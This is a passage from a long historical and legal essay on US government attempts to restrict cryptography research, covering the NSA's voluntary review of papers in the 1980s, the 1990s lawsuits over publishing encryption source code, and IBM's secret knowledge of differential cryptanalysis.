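With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver need the same key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution, public-key cryptography, in which each person has two keys and publishes one. Anyone can use the published key to lock a message, but only the other key unlocks it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, RSA. The receiver multiplies two large primes to get *n*, and publishes *n* along with an exponent *a*. The sender raises the message to the power *a*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. If *n* is 55 and *a* is 3, the message 2 becomes 8. The receiver raises 8 to the power 27, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 2, the original message. Finding the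 27 is easy for someone who knows that 55 is 5 times 11, but if the primes have fifty digits, no method known in 1977 could find them from *n* fast enough.

*Scientific American* described RSA that August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. British government cryptographers had found the same ideas earlier but kept them secret.

Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material. The agency's own historians nevertheless wrote that it had regarded their technique as classified. The NSA was in effect applying the born-secret rule without a statute that authorized it. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" for the claim that private ideas in cryptography were secret from birth.

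### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, on Admiral Bobby Inman's first day as director of the NSA, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University that included more work on cryptography. Meyer warned that publishing such work might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's export rules for weapons, which also covered cipher equipment. He didn't name Hellman but listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. Meyer gave only his home address, and reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

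Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer and explained that he had already tried to avoid trouble by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Three days before the symposium, the lawyer concluded that publishing was legal, but noted that "at least one contrary view" existed. As Hellman remembers it, the lawyer added that Stanford would defend him if he was prosecuted, but couldn't go to jail for him.

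The lawyer was more worried about Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying for their defence, and a long court case would harm a young researcher more than it would a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On October 10 they stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers.

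Rivest stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper after MIT's lawyers advised him to. Landau writes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, a 1983 article for mathematicians, that the three inventors later decided to present their work at the symposium and resume the mailings. The government took no action against anyone.

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the letter and concluded in 1978 that Meyer had acted on his own. That may well be right, but the letter still delayed one important paper and kept two students from presenting their own work. It had these effects because the export rules were vague and the penalties serious, so even a lawyer who thought publication was legal couldn't promise that nobody would prosecute.

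### The fight over grants

Many of these researchers depended on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of American basic research. In June 1975 one of its grantees, who also worked with the NSA, told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field and asked the NSF's lawyers to check. Six days later they told him that they could find no such law and the NSA's lawyers didn't know of one either.

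In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. When he replied that he had already looked into this, they dropped the claim and remarked offhand that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them grant proposals for comment, but he refused secret reviews, in which the NSA would tell him not to fund a proposal but not explain why.

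Three weeks later one of the visitors, Cecil Corry, thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grant applications. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, told his own superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. In November Pasta wrote to Corry that the NSF would treat the NSA's comments as ordinary technical reviews, which applicants could ask to see.

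A similar misunderstanding, if it was one, happened at a higher level in 1978. The NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA set up a small unclassified research programme at universities, costing perhaps $2–3 million. Inman welcomed the suggestion but described it as a proposal that the NSA "assume responsibility for much of that work".

Reviewing proposals was a poor way to catch dangerous ideas. The NSA had approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, and its historians complained that the wording of the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The reviewers were not necessarily careless, since a mathematician applying for a grant often doesn't know what the work will produce, and a reviewer can't know either.

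The quarrel became public in August 1980. An NSF official phoned Adleman and told him that the foundation would not fund part of his research. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". The next day Inman phoned and offered to have the NSA pay for the work instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

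Inman told *Science* that he had only suggested Adleman's and Rivest's proposals as good ones for starting the NSA's own funding. Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant to the National Academy of Sciences (not the nuclear historian Wellerstein), wrote in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that the NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Both explanations may be true, because an agency that pays for research can set conditions on it.

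The NSF gave Adleman his grant that December, with a new clause that required him to tell the foundation at once about any results that might need classifying and to let it review them before publication. If the foundation reviewed them, he had to wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the results, he had to help secure his notes and papers.

MIT objected to the clause when Rivest's grant came up. It said the clause conflicted with its policy and was unnecessary, since MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

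The NSF kept its right to fund cryptography, but the NSA started its own unclassified grants in fiscal 1982. According to NSA historians, Inman also got the Office of Naval Research to promise to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Funding agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so it is hard to know how much research these arrangements affected.

### Inman's case for control

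Inman's arguments were better than Meyer's letter or the grant disputes suggest. An agency that reads foreign messages depends on other governments not knowing that their ciphers are weak. If an American professor publishes an attack on a type of cipher, a government using that type may switch to something stronger, and the United States may lose that source of intelligence. The NSA can't easily warn the professor beforehand, because the warning would reveal which attacks work. This may be why its staff wouldn't tell Hellman what to avoid.

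Academic research also posed a serious danger to America's own codes, because academics might independently find principles that the NSA had used in secret equipment. According to Wallerstein, some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last through 2030. A new theoretical paper could therefore expose old machines that the government couldn't quickly replace.

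In March 1980 Inman told a House subcommittee that none of the ideas academics had published so far were new to the government. He was more worried about what the same bright people might do over the next ten years. He also said that the country had already lost vital information through publication, and that the House Intelligence Committee had seen the evidence, which he couldn't discuss in public.

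The export rules covered equipment and closely related technical information, but as far as Inman knew, no law prevented anyone from publishing private cryptographic research inside the United States. In October 1978, in the first press interview by any NSA director, he indicated that he wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been able to classify private work.

Inman's proposal was much more careful than the born-secret rule, though, and would not have made a mathematician's harmless equations secret merely because of their subject. In a speech in January 1979, he said that any restriction should apply only to a "central core" of information likely to have a noticeable effect on national security. Under his proposal, the government would have to prove its case and get a judge's approval, perhaps from a special court that could handle secrets, and promptly compensate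 anyone who lost money.

But Inman also wanted the rules to be as clear as possible "without revealing information damaging to the national security". These aims conflict. If the agency couldn't tell Hellman which topics to avoid, Congress would have trouble writing a statute that told everyone. Congress could instead define the forbidden area broadly, but that would bring back the main problem with the Atomic Energy Act.

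People also had to trust the NSA's account of evidence they couldn't see, and its record made that hard. In the same speech, Inman called it "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard, the government's cipher for unclassified data, to weaken it. Documents released since then show that the NSA tried to get the cipher's designer, IBM, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made it 256 times easier for an attacker to try them all. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found no tampering with the algorithm itself, which may be what Inman had in mind. Corrigan-Gibbs calls his statements misleading, if not incorrect.

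The government's own lawyers disagreed about how far it could restrict private cryptographic research. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised President Carter's science adviser that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on private cryptographic ideas. The office thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. Inman said this opinion did not bind the NSA. He told the subcommittee that people hire lawyers to back up what they already think, and that both sides had done so.

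An internal NSA panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek new laws, or try voluntary cooperation. He seems to have tried for a law first, but the agency's historians describe his bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American companies from Pentagon trade restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might limit academic freedom.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

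The voluntary option needed the academics' agreement. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. The group first met on March 31, 1980. Werner Baum, its chairman, had been chancellor of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee when the NSA obtained its secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device. Davida also served on the group, representing the IEEE's Computer Society. The NSA sent its general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The other six members were Michael Heyman, a law professor about to become chancellor at Berkeley; an official of the American Association of University Professors; and representatives of four engineering, computing and mathematical societies.

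One observer, the mathematician Cipher Deavours, complained that few of the members knew any cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for the NSA. The members didn't seek security clearances, so they could not examine the agency's evidence. Schwartz told them they would have to accept on faith, for the time being, that published cryptography might sometimes endanger the country. In May the group voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, without committing itself to recommending one.

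The House Committee on Government Operations was uneasy about this. It pointed out that by mid-September the academic members had still not received the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules, although others involved had known about it for more than two years.

The group considered a compulsory system in which authors would have to submit every paper in a field defined by the NSA. It rejected this partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed, and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more willingly if they had a choice. In the autumn, a subcommittee led by Heyman drafted a plan that was "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Authors could decide whether to submit a paper, but if they and the agency disagreed, the government might go to court to stop publication.

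The final version dropped the compulsory element. On January 5, 1981, the group approved a two-year trial in which neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the NSA's advice.

Davida voted against it and wrote a dissent. He thought basic research was difficult to separate from practical applications in computer science, where a programmer could quickly turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher. He also worried that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that officials would use the group's report to argue for it. He wrote that the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others", and he considered weak ciphers in banks and businesses a greater danger than published research.

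A panel advising the NSF took a similar view that July, calling the review system "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage American research. The panel thought that cryptography was no more dangerous than many other areas of basic science and had received special treatment only because a single agency had controlled it for almost thirty years.

Davida's fear of a compulsory system did not come true, but it was reasonable at the time. The NSA had told the group that it was also considering asking Congress for a law, so researchers knew that review might become compulsory if too few of them volunteered.

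### How the review worked

The NSA consulted the professional societies about which subjects it wanted to review. An author working on one of them could send a manuscript to the agency and a journal at the same time. The agency was supposed to reply promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any cuts, changes or delays it wanted. Heyman's draft had called for strict time limits on the agency's staff. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five people with security clearances, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee could only advise the agency, whose decision was not binding on the author.

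Professional societies helped the NSA but didn't enforce its requests. The American Mathematical Society publicised the requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit their papers to the agency but didn't check whether they had.

In 1982 Wallerstein counted about 46 papers received by the NSA, which thought two of them could affect national security. The agency and the authors settled both cases. By January 1988, according to Landau, the total had passed 500. The agency no longer gave exact figures, but said it had requested changes in "a small number" of papers. At least one researcher had withheld work completely because the NSA asked. In 1989 a spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received. At that rate, about 35 of the first 500 would have met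 some objection.

These figures suggest that the reviewers were restrained, at least with the people who cooperated. But the figures would not include papers that researchers withheld because they expected an objection, or work they avoided to stay out of trouble. Landau found that some computer scientists thought even voluntary review had a chilling effect, although relations with the NSA had become fairly comfortable. She also noted that review made it much easier for the agency to keep up with its competitors, because they sent it their papers.

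The NSA was not fully satisfied either. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper, containing a radical breakthrough, might slip through. It also disliked authors submitting to a journal and to the agency at the same time, presumably because other experts would already have copies by the time the NSA objected.

### Merkle's paper

In 1989 Merkle, one of the two students who had stood silently on stage at Cornell, was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, to run quickly on ordinary computers. The Data Encryption Standard rearranges individual bits, which is easy on a special chip but slow in software. Khufu splits a 64-bit block of text into two halves and uses one byte of the left half to pick one of 256 entries from a table. It combines that entry with the right half, rotates the left half to bring up a new byte, swaps the halves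 and repeats. Merkle expected most users to run 16, 24 or 32 of these rounds. The tables depend on the user's key, so an eavesdropper doesn't know their contents.

Xerox showed the paper to the government because it wanted a licence to export a program, rather than through the usual voluntary route. Xerox executives said that NSA officials had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not be published, but the NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, *The New York Times*).

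Merkle had sent the paper to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. On July 13 Gilmore posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached more than 8,000 sites worldwide. Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox if the company published the paper. Xerox's vice president for research denied this and said the company had made a business decision that had nothing to do with the NSA.

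The export rules exempted information that anyone could buy, so Gilmore offered printed copies for $10 each and argued that this made the paper published and therefore legal to send abroad. Nobody prosecuted him, and Xerox decided not to sue. Gilmore had written that Merkle wanted people to be able to see and use the work, but Merkle sent the network a short note saying he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

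If Gilmore was right about the threat, the NSA had much more influence as Xerox's customer than as Merkle's reviewer. It had no such influence over Gilmore, who pointed out that he sold nothing to the agency. The case also confirmed the NSA's worry about simultaneous review, because the paper had circulated among experts for months before anyone objected.

### Why the scheme faded

The voluntary system lasted about a decade and does not seem to have ended formally. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because people found so many new uses for cryptography.

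Wallerstein had explained in 1982 that the system suited the field because only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject as well as anyone, and few papers caused it problems. As computer networks spread, more companies and researchers needed ciphers, and many of them had no connection to the small group that had agreed to cooperate. An informal arrangement would be hard to maintain among thousands of people in many countries.

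Inman has since changed his mind about some of this. He said people outside governments adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He also put more weight on protecting private computers after foreign hackers stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design. If he had to decide again, he said, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good ciphers available to companies as well as to the government.

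### The rule for other sciences

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in fields beyond cryptography, such as computing, lasers and crop forecasting, should also consider voluntary review. He warned that if they refused, public anger at the Soviet Union's use of American technology would probably lead Congress to pass a stricter law.

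Universities were already arguing with the government over export rules and foreign visitors. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists prepublication review clauses and NSA review of conference papers among the causes of the conflict. The Academies responded to the conflict by setting up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The Corson report of September 1982, which includes Wallerstein's history of the cryptography dispute as an appendix, accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology but found that very little of the damage came from open scientific communication. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying work that clearly needed secrecy, with limited controls for a narrow grey area in between. The panel thought that keeping the country's scientists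 ahead would make it safer than trying to hide their results.

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government must classify it. Agencies may restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research only as statutes provide.

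This helped universities, because officials who wanted to control a result now had to make a formal decision instead of relying on hints and requests. But the exception for statutes leaves the Atomic Energy Act, secrecy orders and export controls in place. The definition is also somewhat circular, because research under a contract that lets the sponsor block publication may no longer count as fundamental, so the directive may not protect it. And because the directive concerns federally funded work, it doesn't give private companies a right to publish.

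The George W. Bush administration confirmed in 2001 that NSDD-189 was still in force. No later president is known to have revoked it, so it appears to still be in force in 2026, although a president could change it without asking Congress.

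## What did the encryption cases of the 1990s decide about publishing code?

Researchers could ignore the NSA's voluntary review, but breaking the export rules cited in Joseph Meyer's 1977 letter could still mean prison. In the 1990s an engineer, a graduate student and a law professor each sued for the right to publish encryption code without a licence. Several judges accepted that source code is speech, but no court had made a rule for the whole country by the time the government gave up most of its controls on publishing encryption code in 2000.

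### How an arms rule came to cover publishing

The ITAR, the arms export rules that Meyer cited, put cryptography on the same list as tanks and body armour. Anyone exporting an item on the list, or "technical data" about one, needed a State Department licence, even if the data was unclassified. Telling a foreigner the data counted as exporting it, even inside the United States.

The rules exempted published information, but the exemption was circular. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted a government contractor's 1980 memorandum, which pointed out that information became exempt once someone had published it domestically, but that publishing it might itself break the rules. A footnote in the rules made authors responsible for getting approval.

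In February 1980 the State Department tried to calm researchers by explaining in a newsletter that the footnote did not require review before publication. The rules did not cover basic mathematics, it said, but they did cover algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application". An author could therefore publish such an algorithm in an American journal, but needed a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague at a conference.

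The internet made this distinction hard to keep, because a file posted for American readers is also available abroad. Under a rule of December 1996, putting encryption source code on a website counted as exporting it, unless the site's owner took precautions to keep foreign users out. (Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. A computer translates it into object code, the instructions it runs.) The same source code printed in a book needed no licence.

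### The Justice Department's warning

The government's own lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel had already objected to licensing without meaningful safeguards in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the May 1978 opinion that the NSA rejected. The US Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) summarised the two changes that might make the system constitutional. Officials would need more precise standards for granting and refusing licences, and the government would have to go promptly to a judge whenever it blocked someone from communicating cryptographic information.

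Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, treated the opinion as confidential advice, and the public first saw it when a House subcommittee printed it in 1980. The full committee then told the State Department to rewrite the rules to meet the constitutional objections.

The State Department redrafted its rules on exporting technical data, and in 1981 the Justice Department reviewed the draft. It relied on the case of Edler Industries, an American aerospace company that had sent technical data to a French firm after the government refused it a licence. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that the government could require a licence for such help, but only if the data related directly to weapons and the exporter had reason to know of the intended use. The Justice Department thought a lecturer who, unlike Edler, had no deal with a foreign company was in a completely different position,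 even if she knew that someone might take her ideas abroad and make weapons with them. It considered requiring her to get a licence presumptively unconstitutional.

A later draft was slightly better because it let a university share technical data with its full-time foreign employees, though not with foreign students or guests at a seminar. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) still advised the department to narrow the rules itself rather than wait for a court to do it.

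The US State Department (1995) eventually declined to apply this advice in a letter to Philip Karn, an engineer who wanted to export encryption code on a disk. It argued that the Justice Department's opinions were "inapposite" because they concerned technical data, whereas the rules controlled the software on Karn's disk as a working product.

This argument could apply to much more than disks, because the letter also quoted the ITAR's definition of software, which included "algorithms". If an algorithm is software, and cryptographic software is never technical data, then even a description of a cipher could lose the exemption for published information. A motion in another of the lawsuits, posted online by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2016), made a similar objection, calling algorithms "the very building blocks of mathematics and computer science".

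### Karn: the book and the disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes the source code of several ciphers. Officials answered within three weeks that they did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and they told him it was a munition. He lost two appeals within the department and sued in September 1995.

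In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belongs on the munitions list, so he could not consider whether it made sense to treat the disk and the book differently. He could hear the First Amendment claim, but called Karn's constitutional arguments "meritless".

Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech. He applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, in which the Supreme Court had upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. Under that test, the government can restrict expression to pursue an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as it restricts no more speech than it needs to. Richey accepted that officials wanted to stop foreigners from using the code to hide their messages, and that they did not care what ideas it expressed.

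The government admitted that people could also use printed code, but argued that a disk was easier. A disk is easier, but it saves only a few days of typing, which would be a minor obstacle for a foreign intelligence service. Karn later used "Only Americans Can Type!" as the subtitle of his web page on the case.

An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, without deciding whether Richey was right. Richey died that March, and Karn (1999), in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, reported that the new judge had agreed to hear evidence, which might have tested the government's claims about the disk. But new rules in January 2000 made code like Karn's freely exportable, and he let the court dismiss the case as moot. He wrote there that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

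### Bernstein: the licence as a prior restraint

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, had invented a cipher called Snuffle. It uses a hash function, which scrambles data into a short string that is hard to unscramble. Snuffle feeds the secret key and the text encrypted so far into this function, and uses the output to mask the next piece of the message. A receiver with the same key can calculate the same mask and remove it. The export rules generally did not cover hash functions, so Bernstein had shown how to turn an uncontrolled tool into a controlled one with a few lines of code.

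Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper on an encryption method, along with its source code. In 1993 the State Department told him that both were munitions. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion had warned about exactly this treatment of mathematical papers, but the State Department reversed its decision on the paper only after Bernstein sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and compared programming languages to German and French. In December she held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because the State Department had no deadline for deciding and did not have to defend a refusal in court. Her objection resembled advice the Justice Department had given 18 years earlier.

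By then President Clinton had moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Bernstein amended his lawsuit to challenge the department's rules too, and in August 1997 Patel struck them down for much the same reasons.

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority thought cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. But it emphasised that much software is surely not expressive, and it did not extend its ruling to object code. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for making a computer do something.

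The ruling did not take effect immediately, and that September the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened because the new rules came out first, and the case went back to Patel. According to concat (2003), a blog, Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail his case.

Bernstein still objected to the remaining rules. In October 2002 a government lawyer, Tony Coppolino, assured Judge Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) recounts that she relied on such promises and dismissed the lawsuit without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein could continue his work, but a government lawyer's promise protects other researchers much less than a judgment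 would.

Mark and Scher (2025) rightly warn in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* is not binding. The appeals court withdrew its own opinion, and Bernstein's lawsuit ended in dismissal. The paper incorrectly says that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could hear it.

### Junger: the ruling that survived

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for his students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to post the code online.

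In 1998 a district judge ruled against Peter Junger, reasoning that encryption code was mainly a device. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision. It called source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

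But Junger did not win the right to publish without a licence. The Sixth Circuit held that code's usefulness matters in deciding how far the government may regulate it, and suggested a test like Richey's. It then sent the case back to the district court because the rules had changed. Its ruling is still the leading appeals court decision on the subject, as Junger noted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. The ruling binds federal courts in those four states.

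### Speech or device?

A programmer can read source code to learn how a cipher works, and anyone with the right software can turn it into a program that encrypts files. The government's best argument was that a spy can use the program without reading or understanding it, so the code, unlike a bomb manual, can do harm without persuading or teaching anyone.

The best argument for protecting source code is that it is often the clearest way to state a method. A description in English may leave out a step that working code has to include. If a text lost its protection because someone could follow it mechanically, the law would protect vague scientific writing better than precise writing.

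Treating code as speech does not settle these cases. Richey assumed that Karn's code was speech and still ruled against him, while Bernstein won because he challenged the licensing procedure. A licensing system is hard to defend, whatever the code does, if officials can take as long as they like and no judge reviews their decisions. A government that corrected those faults would have a much better chance in court, at least under the test in *Junger*.

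### Why the government gave way

The controls loosened in stages. At the end of 1996 the Commerce Department began to allow exports of products with 56-bit keys if the companies promised to develop systems that would give the authorities access to keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In September 1999 the White House announced that companies could export most products with keys of any length after a technical review. Rules issued in January 2000 put this into effect and also let people post publicly available source code if they emailed the government its location. Since 2021 most people who post such code have not had to send the email.

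Commercial pressure probably explains most of the change for products. American companies were selling deliberately weakened software abroad and losing customers to foreign rivals. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The availability of foreign products strengthened the companies' case. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. But foreign availability alone had not persuaded the government in 1996, when Clinton declared in his order that exports could harm national security even if similar products were available abroad.

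The lawsuits mattered most for source code. The government had just lost in the Ninth Circuit and was waiting for a ruling in *Junger*, and freeing public source code removed the reason for both cases. The timing suggests that officials were trying to avoid a precedent, though they didn't announce this. The government had similarly dropped the *Progressive* case and George Davida's secrecy order before a court could rule on its powers. The lawsuits can't easily explain the decision on products, because they did not give Microsoft a right to sell encrypted software to foreign banks.

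### Later rulings

Code soon received less protection in a copyright case. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. In early 2000 a New York judge ordered the magazine to remove it. Karn (2000), in *DeCSS MPAA New York Opinion*, called the judge's opinion one of the sloppiest he had read in a long time. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order because the order was aimed at what the program did.

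In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to train a Kurdish organisation to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The United States had designated the organisation as terrorist, and Congress had made it a crime to give such organisations training or expert advice. The government argued for the *O'Brien* test, but the Supreme Court refused to use it because "the conduct triggering coverage under the statute consists of communicating a message". The ruling on the test helps researchers, since the government had made much the same argument about code.

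The Court then applied a stricter test and still upheld the ban, by six votes to three. It deferred heavily to officials' view that any help, however peaceful, frees a terrorist group's resources for violence. Judges who defer to officials about lessons in international law might also defer to them about dangerous technical knowledge. But the justices stressed that the ban covered only work done with or for a terrorist group, and left people free to speak independently. In 1981, the Justice Department had similarly distinguished Edler's deal with a French company from a lecture that foreigners might hear. A scientist who posts a paper for everyone is therefore legally safer than one who works directly with such a group or company.

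The export rules returned to court in a case about guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within days, before the State Department, citing the ITAR, told the group to take them down. The group sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. A year later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused by two votes to one.

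The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that a ban would only delay the group if it eventually won, while files posted in the meantime would stay online forever. Judge Warren had made nearly the same comparison in the *Progressive* case. The weakness in both is that a temporary ban becomes easy to get whenever publication is permanent, as it almost always is on the internet, however strong the author's case. The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, thought the government was imposing a prior restraint.

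In 2018 the Trump administration settled by agreeing to let the group publish, but a group of states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the plan. The administration then moved control of most of these files to the Commerce Department, which since 2020 has required a licence to post files that a machine can use directly to make the main part of a gun. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ended the states' challenge to that move because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it, much as Richey had held in Karn's case. The department doesn't seem to have dropped the requirement since then, so posting a file can still count as an export, as it did under the encryption controls.

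New Jersey instead made it a crime in 2018 to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, and Defense Distributed has fought the law in federal courts in Texas and New Jersey. The law punishes people after they distribute the files rather than making them apply for permission first, so the argument that won for Bernstein is much less useful against it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* had already advised in 1981 that export rules could cover far more speech if they punished disclosure instead of licensing it.

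## Did secrecy stop the knowledge from spreading?

American courts have never settled how far the government can go to stop private people from publishing dangerous knowledge. But even a lawful secrecy order achieves little if a rival already has the knowledge or is about to find it. Since 1940, some scientific secrets have lasted for decades, while spies have obtained others within months.

### The attack that IBM kept quiet

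When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard around 1974, its team already knew a powerful, unpublished way of attacking ciphers. The team called it the T attack, and cryptographers now call it differential cryptanalysis. Twenty years later, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained how the team had defended the cipher against it. Coppersmith was one of the designers and admitted to having strong opinions about the subject.

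In each of sixteen rounds, the standard combines pieces of the message with pieces of a secret key and feeds the results into lookup tables. An attacker following a single message soon loses track of it, because the input to each table depends on the unknown key. The attacker can get around this by encrypting two messages and following the difference between them.

Suppose the two pieces of message are 1100 and 1010, which differ in the middle two bits. The cipher combines each with the same piece of key by flipping every bit where the key has a 1. If the key is 0111, the results are 1011 and 1101, which also differ in the middle two bits. Any other key would leave the same difference, so the attacker can ignore the key at this step.

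The tables then turn each difference into a new one, and some outcomes are more likely than others. An attacker can chain likely outcomes together to predict the final difference. Most pairs of messages won't match the prediction, but a pair that does reveals some of the key.

IBM's designers chose tables in which any given difference led to the same outcome in at most 8 of 32 possible pairs. They connected the tables so that a difference had to pass through many of them, each cutting the attacker's odds to a quarter or less. As a result, the best attack of this kind on the full cipher requires a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

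After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its design secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. The attack worked on many other ciphers, and Coppersmith writes that disclosing it would have reduced America's lead over other countries in cryptography.

Outsiders worked out differential cryptanalysis gradually. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of the American Data Encryption Standard in 1989, but didn't reveal how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed with several papers. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, records that Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier knowledge only shortly before the book went to the publisher.

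The attack therefore stayed secret from the public for about sixteen years. Soviet cryptographers may have found it earlier, and they would have had no reason to announce it. The NSA has not disclosed what it gained from the secrecy, but it could presumably read some foreign messages that cipher designers would have protected if they had known about the attack.

The silence also did some damage in the United States. Many people suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in its cipher, when it was hiding the cipher's resistance to the attack. American designers knew as little about the attack as foreign ones. Biham and Shamir extended it to hash functions because of Snefru, a design by Ralph Merkle, the cryptographer whose paper on Khufu had caused the trouble at Xerox.

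### Public-key cryptography, found twice

James Ellis worked on secure communications at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage the huge number of secret keys they needed. Ellis, like everyone else, assumed that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

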